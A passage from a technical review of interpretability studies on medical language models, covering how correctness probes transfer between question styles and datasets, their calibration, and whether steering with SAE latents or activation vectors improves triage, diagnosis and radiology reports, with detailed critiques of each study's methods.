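For the specialty test, the team used existing tags to sort 351 of the questions into 15 specialties. They trained probes on seven specialties and tested them on the other eight, all in textbook style. Scores dropped by an average of 0.031 over five random splits. That is hard to tell from no drop, because the scores on familiar specialties had intervals about 0.2 wide. Performance still varied by specialty, with average AUROC over all models and styles ranging from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology.

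### Moving to another exam

The same probes scored about 0.65 on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, which is a loss of 0.12. On MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams, they scored 0.56, a loss of 0.21. These losses should be compared with a style loss of 0.160, not 0.10, because Mishra and colleagues chose the layers for these tests using MedQA questions. Changing the style therefore lowered the score more than moving to MMLU did, so their conclusion that a change of exam can do much more damage than a change of style holds only for MedMCQA.

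The format of the questions doesn't seem to explain the loss on MedMCQA, although a test of 100 questions could miss a small effect. MedQA questions describe a patient at length, while MedMCQA questions average 14 words. To test whether this matters, Claude expanded 100 MedMCQA questions into patient stories and left the two answers to each unchanged. For example, a question about what to do next for a "concentric teeth bite mark on forearm" became a story about a 28-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department after a fight. The probes scored 0.559 on the expanded questions, compared with 0.561 on the original collection.

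When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the score rose to 0.727, close to the score on MedQA itself. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the answers. Mishra and colleagues infer, by ruling out other causes, that the most likely reason is how the examiners wrote the wrong answers.

Another possible reason is that Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. Probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, where length doesn't help identify the right answer, scored 0.653 instead of 0.775. Mishra and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons because the same procedure produced the inputs in every condition. That is true of the style and specialty tests, but the 0.21 drop compares rewritten MedQA answers with original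 MedMCQA ones. Part of the drop probably occurs because the original answers lack Claude's writing habits, which has nothing to do with medicine or the exam. The probes scored 0.65 on MMLU, about the same as probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers.

The paper shows that a probe trained on MedMCQA can score 0.766 there, but that result also uses rewritten answers. The original items may be harder for any probe to judge, in which case the low score would be weak evidence about whether the direction carries over.

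To test the probes on questions from real patients, the team took 84 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit and physicians had answered. Claude extracted a correct claim from each physician's reply and changed a word or two to make it false, so the true and false claims were almost equally long. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models. Length can't explain the first two scores, so the larger models seem to have a signal that persists when both the writer and the source change.

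### Usable rankings, unusable probabilities

A probe also outputs a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that an answer is right. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into ten groups by predicted probability, then average the gaps between each group's prediction and the share of its answers that were right. This error averaged 0.341 over the 16 combinations of model and style, meaning the predictions were off by about 34 percentage points. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to convert scores into probabilities, lowered the error to 0.135, but only one combination got below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration. Fitting the curve also requires labelled answers.

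The best alarm threshold also varied widely with writing style. For Llama, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial style. Some errors were extreme. On a question about p-values, Llama's probe assigned the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the right one 0.003. It also assigned 0.000 to a correct statement that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent". Mishra and colleagues found a general tendency to reject true statements that contain a negation.

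On the two larger models, the probe had no clear advantage over the model's own output. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its reply ranked answers about as well as the probe did. This method's score also fell less when the style changed (0.063, compared with 0.095 for the probe). It needs only the probabilities for the first word of the reply, so it takes hardly any more computing than the probe.

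### Predicting an error before the answer exists

Clinics would often like to know when a model is about to make a mistake, so they can send the question to a person instead. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested probes for predicting such mistakes in Gemma-3-4B on nine collections of medical questions, including exam questions, patient forums, drug enquiries and online consultations. The probe read the activation just before the model began its answer. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, then labelled the finished answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference.

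Probes trained on one collection had an average AUROC of 0.624 on new questions from that collection and 0.558 on questions from the others, so they lost more than half of their small margin over chance. AUROC ranged from 0.38 for one pair of collections to 0.81 for another. Some of this variation is noise, since three of the collections had only 8 to 10 wrong answers among 130 test questions.

Training on eight collections and testing on the ninth raised the average to 0.627, about the same as training on the target collection (0.637). But this was not clearly better than a classifier that used only the question's words, which scored about 0.58. Two of the collections shared near-duplicate exam questions and two others drew on the same forum, but removing both members of a pair from training made little difference.

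Jafar and colleagues then kept only 250 of the activation's 2,560 coordinates, looking for those that separate right from wrong answers about equally well in every source. For each coordinate in each source, they calculated an F statistic, which compares the gap between the averages for right and wrong answers with the spread inside each group. Their "Stable F" score is the average F divided by how much F varies between sources. With the 250 highest-scoring coordinates, the AUROC on unseen collections rose from 0.627 to 0.689.

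### The random-coordinate control

To test whether the method had found coordinates with a stable connection to error, the team also trained probes on 250 coordinates picked at random. Ten random sets averaged 0.677, which achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The selected coordinates scored 0.012 higher, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.040, so there is no good evidence that they were better than random ones.

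Most of the improvement probably came from having fewer coordinates. The pooled training data had roughly one question per coordinate, so a probe could easily fit peculiarities of the source collections. Removing nine-tenths of the coordinates limits this overfitting, and any 250 will do if the useful signal is spread across most of the activation. The team also trained a probe on all 2,560 coordinates using a different procedure that stops early, and it scored 0.690, which supports this explanation. A standard probe with a stronger penalty on large weights might have done as well, because every full-size probe ended up with the strongest penalty available.

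There is probably a limit to how far activations can be compressed before probes stop transferring. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) compressed the 2,304-entry activations of Gemma-2-2B before training probes on trivia questions. The probes still transferred well to PopQA, a set of questions about less familiar subjects, with 256 dimensions, but transfer dropped sharply below that and was gone at 16. Compression affected performance on the original trivia questions much less. A team that chose the number of dimensions by performance on the source dataset could therefore easily choose too few for transfer.

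### Signs that reverse between sources

A coordinate can have a high F in every source and still be useless for transfer, because F ignores direction. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 on wrong answers and 0 on right ones in an exam collection, and the reverse on a patient forum. If the spread within the groups is the same, F is identical in both sources. This coordinate would rank very highly on Stable F because its F doesn't vary, but a probe trained on the exam collection would use it to rank the forum questions backwards.

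Jafar and colleagues found that only 10.7% of the coordinates Stable F selected pointed the same way in all eight training sources. The rest reversed in at least one source. The directions aren't meaningless, though, because if they were random, less than 1% of coordinates would be expected to agree across all eight.

A reversal can mean that the coordinate tracks something other than error. If it responds to drug names, for example, it will be higher on wrong answers in collections where drug questions are hard and lower in collections where they are easy. A reversal can also be due to chance, since a collection with a 6% error rate has only about 20 wrong answers to train on. Selecting coordinates for a consistent direction didn't solve the problem. One such method raised the share of coordinates whose direction agreed in all eight sources to 58%, but the probes still scored 0.677, the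 same as with random coordinates.

The hospital could check whether its danger feature has the same direction in several departments with labelled data before using it elsewhere. Going by these results, passing that check would be weak evidence that the feature will transfer.

Using unlabelled target data gave mixed results. The team adjusted the source activations to match the variances and correlations of activations from just under 100 unlabelled target questions. With one set of selected coordinates, this raised the average score from 0.657 to 0.691. Most of the gain came from one forum, where the score rose from 0.539 to 0.819 on a test with eight errors. On a collection of African medical questions, the score fell by 0.081.

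### From medical recall to reading

Jafar and colleagues also tested transfer between kinds of task. In five other collections, the model had to give a short answer drawn from a passage. Probes transferred fairly well among these collections, with scores falling from 0.759 to 0.709 on a new collection. But they did no better than guessing when moved between the medical questions and the passage questions. Probes trained on the medical questions averaged 0.500 on the passage questions, and probes trained on the passage questions averaged 0.489 on the medical ones.

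This makes sense if the model fails at the two tasks for different reasons. A medical question without a passage tests what the model can recall, so a signal like "this is unfamiliar" could help predict errors. In the passage task, the answer is in the text, and the model usually fails by picking the wrong part. The topics and marking rules also differ between the tasks, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The near-chance averages include some scores well below 0.5, such as 0.357 for medical probes on one of the passage collections, so the probes may carry over a signal that sometimes predicts the reverse on the new task.

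### Judging an answer or predicting one

The scores from the two studies look comparable, but they measure different abilities.

| | Mishra and colleagues | Jafar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has read | A question and a supplied answer | A question only |
| What the probe predicts | Whether the supplied answer is right | Whether the model's own answer will be wrong |
| Source of the labels | Exam key | Another model's comparison with a reference |
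| Share of wrong answers | Half, by design | 6% to 72% |
| Models | Four | One |
| AUROC in the source setting | 0.775 | 0.624 |
| AUROC in a new setting | 0.65 and 0.56 | 0.558 |

Whether a supplied answer is correct is a property of the input, so the exam key works as a concept label, whereas labels for the model's own errors are outcome labels. A model could recognise a wrong answer it is shown and still give no early sign that it is about to produce one. Both studies include Gemma-3-4B and questions from the same Reddit collection. The probe that judged supplied claims scored 0.606 there, while the pooled probe that predicted the model's own errors scored 0.436. The second figure is based on only eight errors and the studies used different layers, but it would still be a mistake to use one score as an estimate of the other.

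In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a probe that judges each step of a model's written reasoning as soon as the step is finished. The probe uses how much the activations' direction and position change from one layer to the next, rather than the activations themselves. They trained it mostly on MedMCQA questions and tested it on biology questions from a different benchmark. The AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.727 for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.753 to 0.793 for Llama-3.1-8B.

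The score for Llama probably rose because errors on the new questions were easier to detect, not because the probe improved. Scores that involve no training also rose, one of them from 0.532 to 0.720. The Qwen result is more informative. A comparison probe that used activations from all layers fell from 0.735 to 0.679, while the probe based on changes between layers lost very little. This fits Srey and colleagues' finding that some compressed inputs hold up better than raw activations.

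How much a probe loses when moved to another dataset also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested correctness probes across three general question sets. In a Llama model, the probes beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 points on the others. In Gemma and Qwen models, the probes did worse than that baseline on average on datasets they weren't trained on. The nine-collection study used a single Gemma model, so the losses it found may not be typical.

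### Do sparse latents transfer better?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built from SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations, using 113 classification datasets. Eight of these had a shifted test set, for example a translation into another language, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generally did better on the shifted data. One could reasonably have expected the lattent probes to carry over better, because if each latent stands for one recognisable concept, a probe built from a few relevant latents has less opportunity to use peculiarities of the training data.

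Latents and raw activations perform more similarly on the medical datasets. In the study by Jafar and colleagues, scores for probes on 16,384 latents fell from 0.611 to 0.565 when the probes moved between single collections, while scores for probes on raw activations fell from 0.624 to 0.558. The latents lost less, mostly because they started lower. With pooled training, latents scored 0.635 and raw activations 0.627, with an interval for the difference of −0.043 to 0.062. On the passage questions, latents scored lower than raw activations, 0.721 against 0.763, but the interval for that difference also includes zero.

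*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) made a similar comparison in a small model that predicts the next event in a patient's health record. Latents predicted death better than raw activations when the probes could use the whole record, but not when the input was limited to a period that couldn't reveal the outcome. With that limit, raw activations scored 0.914 and latents 0.836 on one set of intensive-care records, and 0.800 and 0.697 on outpatient records. On a second intensive-care set, which the model had not been trained on, the scores were nearly equal at 0.880 and 0.871. Only 21% of the latents reappeared when the SAE was trained from a different random seed.

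A high score for one latent in the source setting is also weaker evidence than it seems, because when there are tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random components predicted concepts from their single best latent about as well as some fully trained SAEs.

Latents make it easier to find out why a transfer failed. Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that their probes relied on irrelevant latents, so they had a language model rank the latents by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the shifted tasks, far less than the probes had lost. The relevant latents were a bigger problem. One detected mentions of living rooms in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because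 it was never active on the French phrase. Tests on English text alone would not have revealed this. A latent for chest pain could fail in the same way at the rural hospital if the nurses there write "CP".

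## What happens when medical features are edited?

The two studies of medical transfer only read the model's activations. That is enough for an alarm, but correcting the assistant's answers would require edits. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested several edits on a triage task much like the hospital's.

The study used 400 cases. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were real, de-identified messages from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged every case and found a hazard in 144. The models answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "same day". Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, a model designed to be easier to interpret, detected 51 (35%).

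### Attempts to correct missed hazards

Steerling-8B computes part of its output from the values of 33,732 named concepts, so researchers can edit a concept by overwriting its value. For each case, Basu and colleagues overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most associated with the case's type of hazard. For Qwen, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and clamped the 20 latents most associated with hazards to their average value on detected hazards, or to twice that value.

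They also steered Qwen with the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones, scaled to length 1. They added this vector at the last token, calling the method "activation patching" at layer 22 and a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23. Both are ordinary steering, one layer apart, so only three of the paper's four methods are distinct.

| Edit | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random edit: corrected, lost |
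|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high natural values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | Not reported |
| Qwen, 20 SAE latents clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
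| Qwen, vector at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases. The edit that Basu and colleagues rate best sets the hazard concepts to zero, which should make the model less likely to detect a hazard if the concepts are named correctly. Detections fell from 47 to 39, but editing random concepts had about the same effect.

Much of the Steerling result may have nothing to do with the edits. The average concept had a value of about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so setting 20 random concepts to zero barely changes their values. Yet 55 of the 132 classifications changed, probably because the model picked words partly at random in the baseline runs. The paper specifies deterministic output only for the Qwen vectors. Running the unedited model a second time would have shown how many answers change without an edit.

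The strongest Qwen vector looks better, raising detections from 65 to 80 at α = 10. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength. At α = 5, a random vector corrected 3 misses but lost 9 detections, while the real vector at layer 23 had a net gain of 10, so the effect is probably specific to the direction. Its size is probably somewhat inflated, because the team describes no separate test set and seems to have computed the vector from the same 144 hazards it used for testing.

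A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't report what any edit did to the 256 benign cases, so we can't tell how many false alarms the edits caused alongside the corrections.

Basu and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that the results suggest "fundamental limitations" of steering a model while it runs. The net gain at layer 23 was still rising at the largest strength they tried (0, 10 and 15 cases at α = 1, 5 and 10), so this vector may be able to correct more than 24% of misses. They also edited only one layer and one token position at a time, in one model with 7 billion parameters.

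### Misses that were differences in wording

Many of the 79 misses may have been scoring errors. The instructions offered "contact doctor" as an example of a recommended action, but that phrase isn't on the list of phrases that count as a detection. The list has "call doctor" and "contact prescriber" instead. The instructions also told the model that a care coordinator had shared the message, so a natural answer was "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which isn't on the list either. When Basu and colleagues scored the same answers with a more tolerant program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, which removed about 40 of the 79 misses.

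They argue that this doesn't bias the measured effects of the edits, because the same program scored the edited and unedited answers. But the steering vector is the difference between "detected" and "missed" cases. If half of the misses differ from the detections mainly in phrasing, the vector may partly encode phrasing, and some of the 19 corrections may be answers that gave the same advice as before, but in words from the list. Scoring the steered answers with the better program would show how many.

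The list is also narrower than the physicians' definition of a hazard. The written cases include 21 privacy problems, 16 problems with taking prescriptions and 10 with reconciling medication lists. Sensible answers to some of these would not mention an ambulance or a same-day appointment. Steerling detected both cardiac emergencies, but only 2 of the 16 prescription problems and none of the 10 medication-list problems. "Hazard" therefore covers several quite different concepts, and there is no strong reason to expect one direction to control them all.

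### An edit with no effect at all

The SAE result seems like the most striking failure. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 3,695 latents were associated with hazards, but clamping the top 20 changed no classifications.

The SAE was poor, though. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 latents. On average, 1,455 latents were active at each token, while each activation had only 3,584 entries, so the dictionary barely simplified the activation, and 20 latents are a small part of it. The long list of associated latents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because latents that respond to the style of the written cases would pass the same test.

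The ordinary, doubled and random edits all produced no changes in 144 hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, which would be another case of self-repair. That is possible, but it doesn't easily explain a result of exactly zero, because replacing Qwen's activation with the SAE's reconstruction normally alters a few outputs even before any latent is edited. An edit that silently failed to reach the model would also produce no changes. The paper doesn't report how much the activation changed, or whether the latents had their new values afterwards, so the result is weak evidence about SAE steering in general.

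### The 53-point gap

The paper's headline figure is a 53-point gap between Qwen's internal knowledge and its output. This is the difference between the AUROC of a linear probe that separated hazards from benign cases (0.982) and the sensitivity of Qwen's answers, which detected 45.1% of the hazards. These two numbers can't be meaningfully subtracted, because sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't. If a model ranked all 400 cases perfectly but flagged only the top 40, its AUROC would be 1.0 and its sensitivity 28%. The same subtraction would give a 72-point gap, even though both numbers come from the same ranking.

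Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, and Qwen's answers were right on 70% under the original scoring. But the two sources differ so much that neither figure is easy to interpret. Hazards made up 132 of the 200 written cases and only 12 of the 200 real messages. A rule that called every written case a hazard and every real message benign would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of

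½ × (132/144 + 188/256) ≈ 0.83

A probe that detected nothing but the difference in style between the two sources could therefore score quite well.

The source can't explain the whole score, however. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked the benign case above the hazard in about 1.8% of hazard-benign pairs, or roughly 660 of 36,864. If all of those errors came from the 8,976 pairs within the written cases, the AUROC there would still be about 0.93. For the real messages, which supply only 2,256 pairs, the AUROC could be as low as 0.71. Basu and colleagues report the models' baseline detection rates separately for each source, but pool the two sources for the probe and every Qwen edit.

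The probe already scored 0.964 at the first layer, where the activations still depend mostly on individual words, and the rest of the network added less than 0.02. A classifier that only counted words might do nearly as well. The probe therefore shows that the information is in the text and that Qwen's activations preserve it, but it is weak evidence that Qwen identified the danger to a patient and then failed to act on it.

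Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. This is essentially the hospital's alarm, so the score on real messages matters most, but twelve hazards are too few to measure that score with any precision.

### Where the medical latents are active

An edit can also fail because researchers make it at the wrong token. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked at where medical latents are active in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They gave the models 60 triage cases in two formats. The model either answered freely or saw the same description followed by instructions and had to pick one of four lettered options, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department).

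The format affected accuracy, but the direction varied by model. Free text raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in the smaller Gemma model and lowered it by 10.0 in the larger one. Accuracy also fell by 6.7 points in Qwen, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

In each model, the team chose three latents that respond to medical text and rarely to everyday questions. These latents reached their highest values inside the case description at least 98% of the time. At the last token before the letter, all three were inactive in all 60 cases. To estimate how much each latent directly favours a letter, the team calculated

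contribution = latent value × (decoder direction · letter direction)

where the letter direction is the one that the model's final step uses to score that letter. An inactive latent contributes nothing. In the Gemma models, latents that peaked on the instructions or the answer options accounted for more than 91% of the total contribution, ignoring sign.

The informative result is the medical latents' inactivity at the last token. The latents also behaved almost identically in the two formats, but that was guaranteed because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the description can't affect the activations within it.

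Even so, the model may still carry information about the patient at that point. The three latents distinguish medical text from other text, which isn't the same as distinguishing urgent cases from routine ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained probes to detect whether emergency care was an acceptable answer, and found that some of this information remained in the Gemma models but not in Qwen.

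| Model, letter format | AUROC in the description | AUROC at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Part of the drop may come from a difference in method, because the first column uses each latent's highest value over the whole description and the second uses a single token.

These measurements suggest where to intervene, though none of them is itself an intervention. If the triage assistant's danger latent behaved like these medical latents, removing it at the last token would do nothing, because its value there is already zero. Raising it there would give it a value it never has at that position on ordinary notes, so the edit could show control but not use. A better test of use would copy the latent's values between matched notes at the tokens in the description, where it is active. The edit would also have to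 be early enough in the network for later attention blocks to carry the change to the last token. In the smaller Gemma model, the team read the latents at layer 29 of 34, which leaves few later attention blocks to carry the change.

The strongest triage vector has a related weakness. Basu and colleagues seem to have computed it from activations averaged over the whole case, but they added it only at the last token. If the model represents danger differently at that token, the vector would not match that representation.

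Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried two small edits on the smaller Gemma model. Removing three latents that respond to the answer format, or steering against the average difference between the formats, changed at most 2 of 60 answers. Removing the latents changed the activation by only about 0.4% of its length on average, so this null result is weak evidence. They also cite their earlier work, in which ablating the three medical latents in this model lowered its accuracy on medical exam questions but not on other subjects. Those latents can therefore affect an answer even though they are inactive when the model gives it.

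A change to the prompt did much more than either edit. The smaller Gemma model often chose B (see a doctor within a few weeks) when the right answer was C (within 24 to 48 hours). When the team reassigned the letters to the options in all 23 other orders, average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, about the same as with free text. The hospital could try reassigning the letters in its assistant's prompts before editing any activations.

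### Steering towards a known diagnosis

The triage edits pushed every case in the same direction. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, instead used a different direction for each broad type of disease. They worked with hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had already assigned to one of 17 chapters of the ICD-9 classification, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. A "concept center" is the direction

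v = D (z̄_in − z̄_out)

where z̄_in is the average list of SAE latent values on notes from the chapter, z̄_out is the average on all other notes, and D is the SAE's decoder. The edit adds this direction to the residual stream, so it changes many latents at once and has no effect on the rest of the activation.

The researchers asked 11 Qwen and Gemma models to pick the chapter of each note's main diagnosis from a lettered list, and added the direction for the correct chapter at the last token. They split the notes into two halves with no patients in common, chose the layer and strength on one half, and measured the change in the correct letter's probability on the other. They also tested random directions, directions for the wrong chapter, directions built from shuffled labels, and the directions that most directly raise each letter's score.

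| Model | Probability without edit | Change | Change compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

The effect is clear in all five Qwen-family models and small or absent in most of the Gemma models. The last column can mislead, as it does for Gemma-3-4B-pt, where nearly all of the 0.041 comes from random directions making the model worse. The chapter's own direction hardly helped.

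Adding a direction at a strength chosen for its effect shows that the direction can control the model's output, but does not establish that the model uses it, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply when they describe the concept centers as "causally used". Their study adds to the evidence that reading and editing work best in different places. In the Qwen models, the chapter was about equally readable at every depth, but edits worked best roughly 60% to 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B-Base, an edit in that range had more than ten times the effect of one at other depths where the chapter was just as readable.

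The lettered list printed in the paper has an error. From option G onward, each chapter name appears with the code range of the next chapter. "Diseases of the Circulatory System", for example, has codes 460–519, which belong to respiratory disease. A heart attack has code 410, so it falls in the range printed beside "Diseases of the Sense Organs". If the models received this list, the right letter for 11 of the 17 options depends on whether one goes by the name or the codes, which makes the baseline probabilities, and possibly the changes, hard to interpret.

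Three models also wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes each while the edit was active. Steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes. Steering in random directions didn't help, and steering towards the wrong chapter made the diagnoses worse.

These gains are small given that someone has to know the right chapter before choosing the direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use the department instead, steering towards circulatory disease in a cardiology clinic. That would help patients whose illness matches the department. But a patient with a blood clot in the lung who ends up in orthopaedics would get the wrong direction, and such patients need an assistant most. An emergency department sees every kind of illness, so knowing the department wouldn't help choose a direction there.

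A prompt can give the model the same hint. On the classification task, telling the models that they were specialists in the relevant field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. Accuracy and average probability are different measures, but these results don't suggest that the edit uses the information better. The prompt was also safer, since naming the wrong specialty did little or no harm.

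### Steering radiology reports

A radiology model writes a whole report, so an edit can succeed or fail in many more ways than in triage. MAIRA-2 drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report from the images and the patient's earlier records. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MAIRA-2's middle layer. It has the same number of latents as the triage SAE but was trained on 34.7 million token activations, over 500 times as many.

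A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the team tested whether the description predicted when the latent would be active on new text. Only 288 of the 16,384 latents (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which is about chance level. The team steered with some of the best-described latents by adding ten times each latent's decoder direction at every token. Another language model compared the steered and unsteered reports for 7,906 X-rays, looking for changes related to the latent's description and for any other significant changes.

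Even the most successful latent changed only its intended target in 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports didn't change, and unintended changes were generally more common than intended ones. Editing a latent described as detecting fluid around the lungs did add such fluid to reports. But editing a latent described as "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" added a collapsed lung to one report and no mention of a telephone. Some reports should have stayed the same. For example, an edit that adds fluid shouldn't change a report that already describes fluid on both sides.

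Bouzid and colleagues compared steered reports only with unsteered ones, so it isn't clear how many of the unintended changes would have followed from any edit of that size. Latents with large intended effects when raised also tended to have large ones when lowered (a rank correlation of 0.90 across 67 latents). The researchers take this as a sign that the features remain roughly linear well below their usual values. It could also mean that some topics, such as those that appear in most reports, are easy to disturb in either direction.

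An edit can also count as a success here without making the report more accurate. In one case, the unsteered report ruled out fluid around the lungs and the steered one described some. The judge gave the edit full marks for the intended change, but it compared only the two reports and didn't check which one matched the X-ray. The test validates only the latent's name and its control over the text.

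### Choosing latents by their effect on errors

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose latents by how removing them changed a report's errors, regardless of what the latents seemed to mean. They studied three radiology models, RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. At each of four layers, they shortlisted the roughly 500 latents whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then ablated each latent on 100 validation X-rays and measured the change in false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. They counted these errors with GREEN, a language model trained to compare a draft with the radiologist's report.

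Latents whose removal reduced errors went on a list to suppress, and those whose removal increased errors went on a list to boost. The final edit sets the first group to zero and doubles the second, giving new latent values z′. It then adds only the difference that this makes:

h′ = h + α[decode(z′) − decode(z)]

This keeps out the SAE's reconstruction error. An earlier version that blended in the full reconstruction damaged the reports badly once α reached 0.25.

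The team chose α and the number of latents on validation data and ran each final configuration once on 3,314 test X-rays. A weighted average of four report scores rose by 5.4% for RadVLM (1.7 points out of 100), 7.2% for LLaVA-Rad (2.4 points) and 17.0% for CheXOne (4.2 points). The CheXOne percentage looks wrong, because the paper gives the starting average as 25.0, but applying its stated weights to its own four scores gives 26.6. The recalculated average rises to 29.2, a gain of 9.7%.

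The reports didn't all become more accurate either. With RadVLM, the total number of significant errors went up.

| Significant errors, RadVLM | MIMIC-CXR, unedited | MIMIC-CXR, edited | IU-Xray, unedited | IU-Xray, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | 2,140 | 2,363 |
| Missed findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | 6,498 | 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | 203 | 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | 310 | 245 |
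| All types, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 | 9,565 | 8,852 |

The GREEN score can rise even when there are more errors, because it is the number of matched findings divided by matched findings plus errors. A report with two matched findings and four errors, one of which is a missed finding, scores 2/6, or 0.33. If an edit recovers the missed finding but adds two false ones, the report has three matches and five errors, and its score rises to 3/8, or 0.38. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the change as a shift towards more complete reporting. They argue that missing a collapsed lung does more harm than adding a redundant remark about a normal heart. That is true, but the GREEN totals don't show how many of the 1,112 additional false findings were harmless. In one example, the edited model reported fluid around the lungs and a partly collapsed lung on a normal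 X-ray that the model had described correctly before the edit.

The danger edit in the worked triage test had the same problem. An edit that makes a model mention more findings will catch more real ones and invent more false ones, and an instruction to be thorough might do the same. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues leave for future work any comparison with other methods that need no retraining, and they don't report results for an equally large edit to random latents. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on having found the right latents.

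The screening seems to have been noisy. At layer 24, removing 494 of the 500 shortlisted latents increased false findings, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them were preventing false findings. All 500 comparisons used the same 100 unedited reports, so if those reports happened to contain unusually few false findings, almost any edit would appear to add some. Random edits to the same reports would have shown how large this shared shift was. The individual effects are also small. Suppressing one latent reduced missed findings by 0.09 per report, or nine errors in the whole sample, and some of the most extreme of 500 such estimates will be due to luck.

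This also weakens the finding in the paper's title. Across the three models, the boosted latents had similar effects on the four error types, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.95 between the models' average effects. The suppressed latents' effects were less similar. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that the models share ways of writing good reports but make errors in different ways. However, if removing almost any latent increases certain errors, the boosted latents would have similar effects even if the models shared no specific mechanism.

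Still, these edits clearly changed the reports, whereas the triage SAE edit changed nothing. Several differences could explain this. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues selected latents by the effect of removing them, used SAEs with only 64 active latents per token, and edited four layers at every generated token. Their measure was also more sensitive, because a report contains many findings and a small edit can change the count, while a triage answer is scored only on whether it contains a phrase from the list.

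The edit also carried over to a second collection, IU-Xray, without further training or tuning. Missed findings fell from 1.96 to 1.71 per report and false findings rose from 0.65 to 0.71, a better trade-off than on the original data. The weighted average rose by 2.5 points, although one of its four scores fell by 2.2. For a hospital without labels, this is the most encouraging result among these studies, because the team needed radiologists' reports from only one collection to choose the edit, although they still needed the IU-Xray reports to confirm that it worked there.

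## Which claims can be tested without an answer key?

The rural hospital has no equivalent of the radiologists' reports used to check whether the edit worked on IU-Xray. It can still test part of the claim it wants to make about the danger feature, because that claim combines several statements that need different evidence.

### What each claim needs

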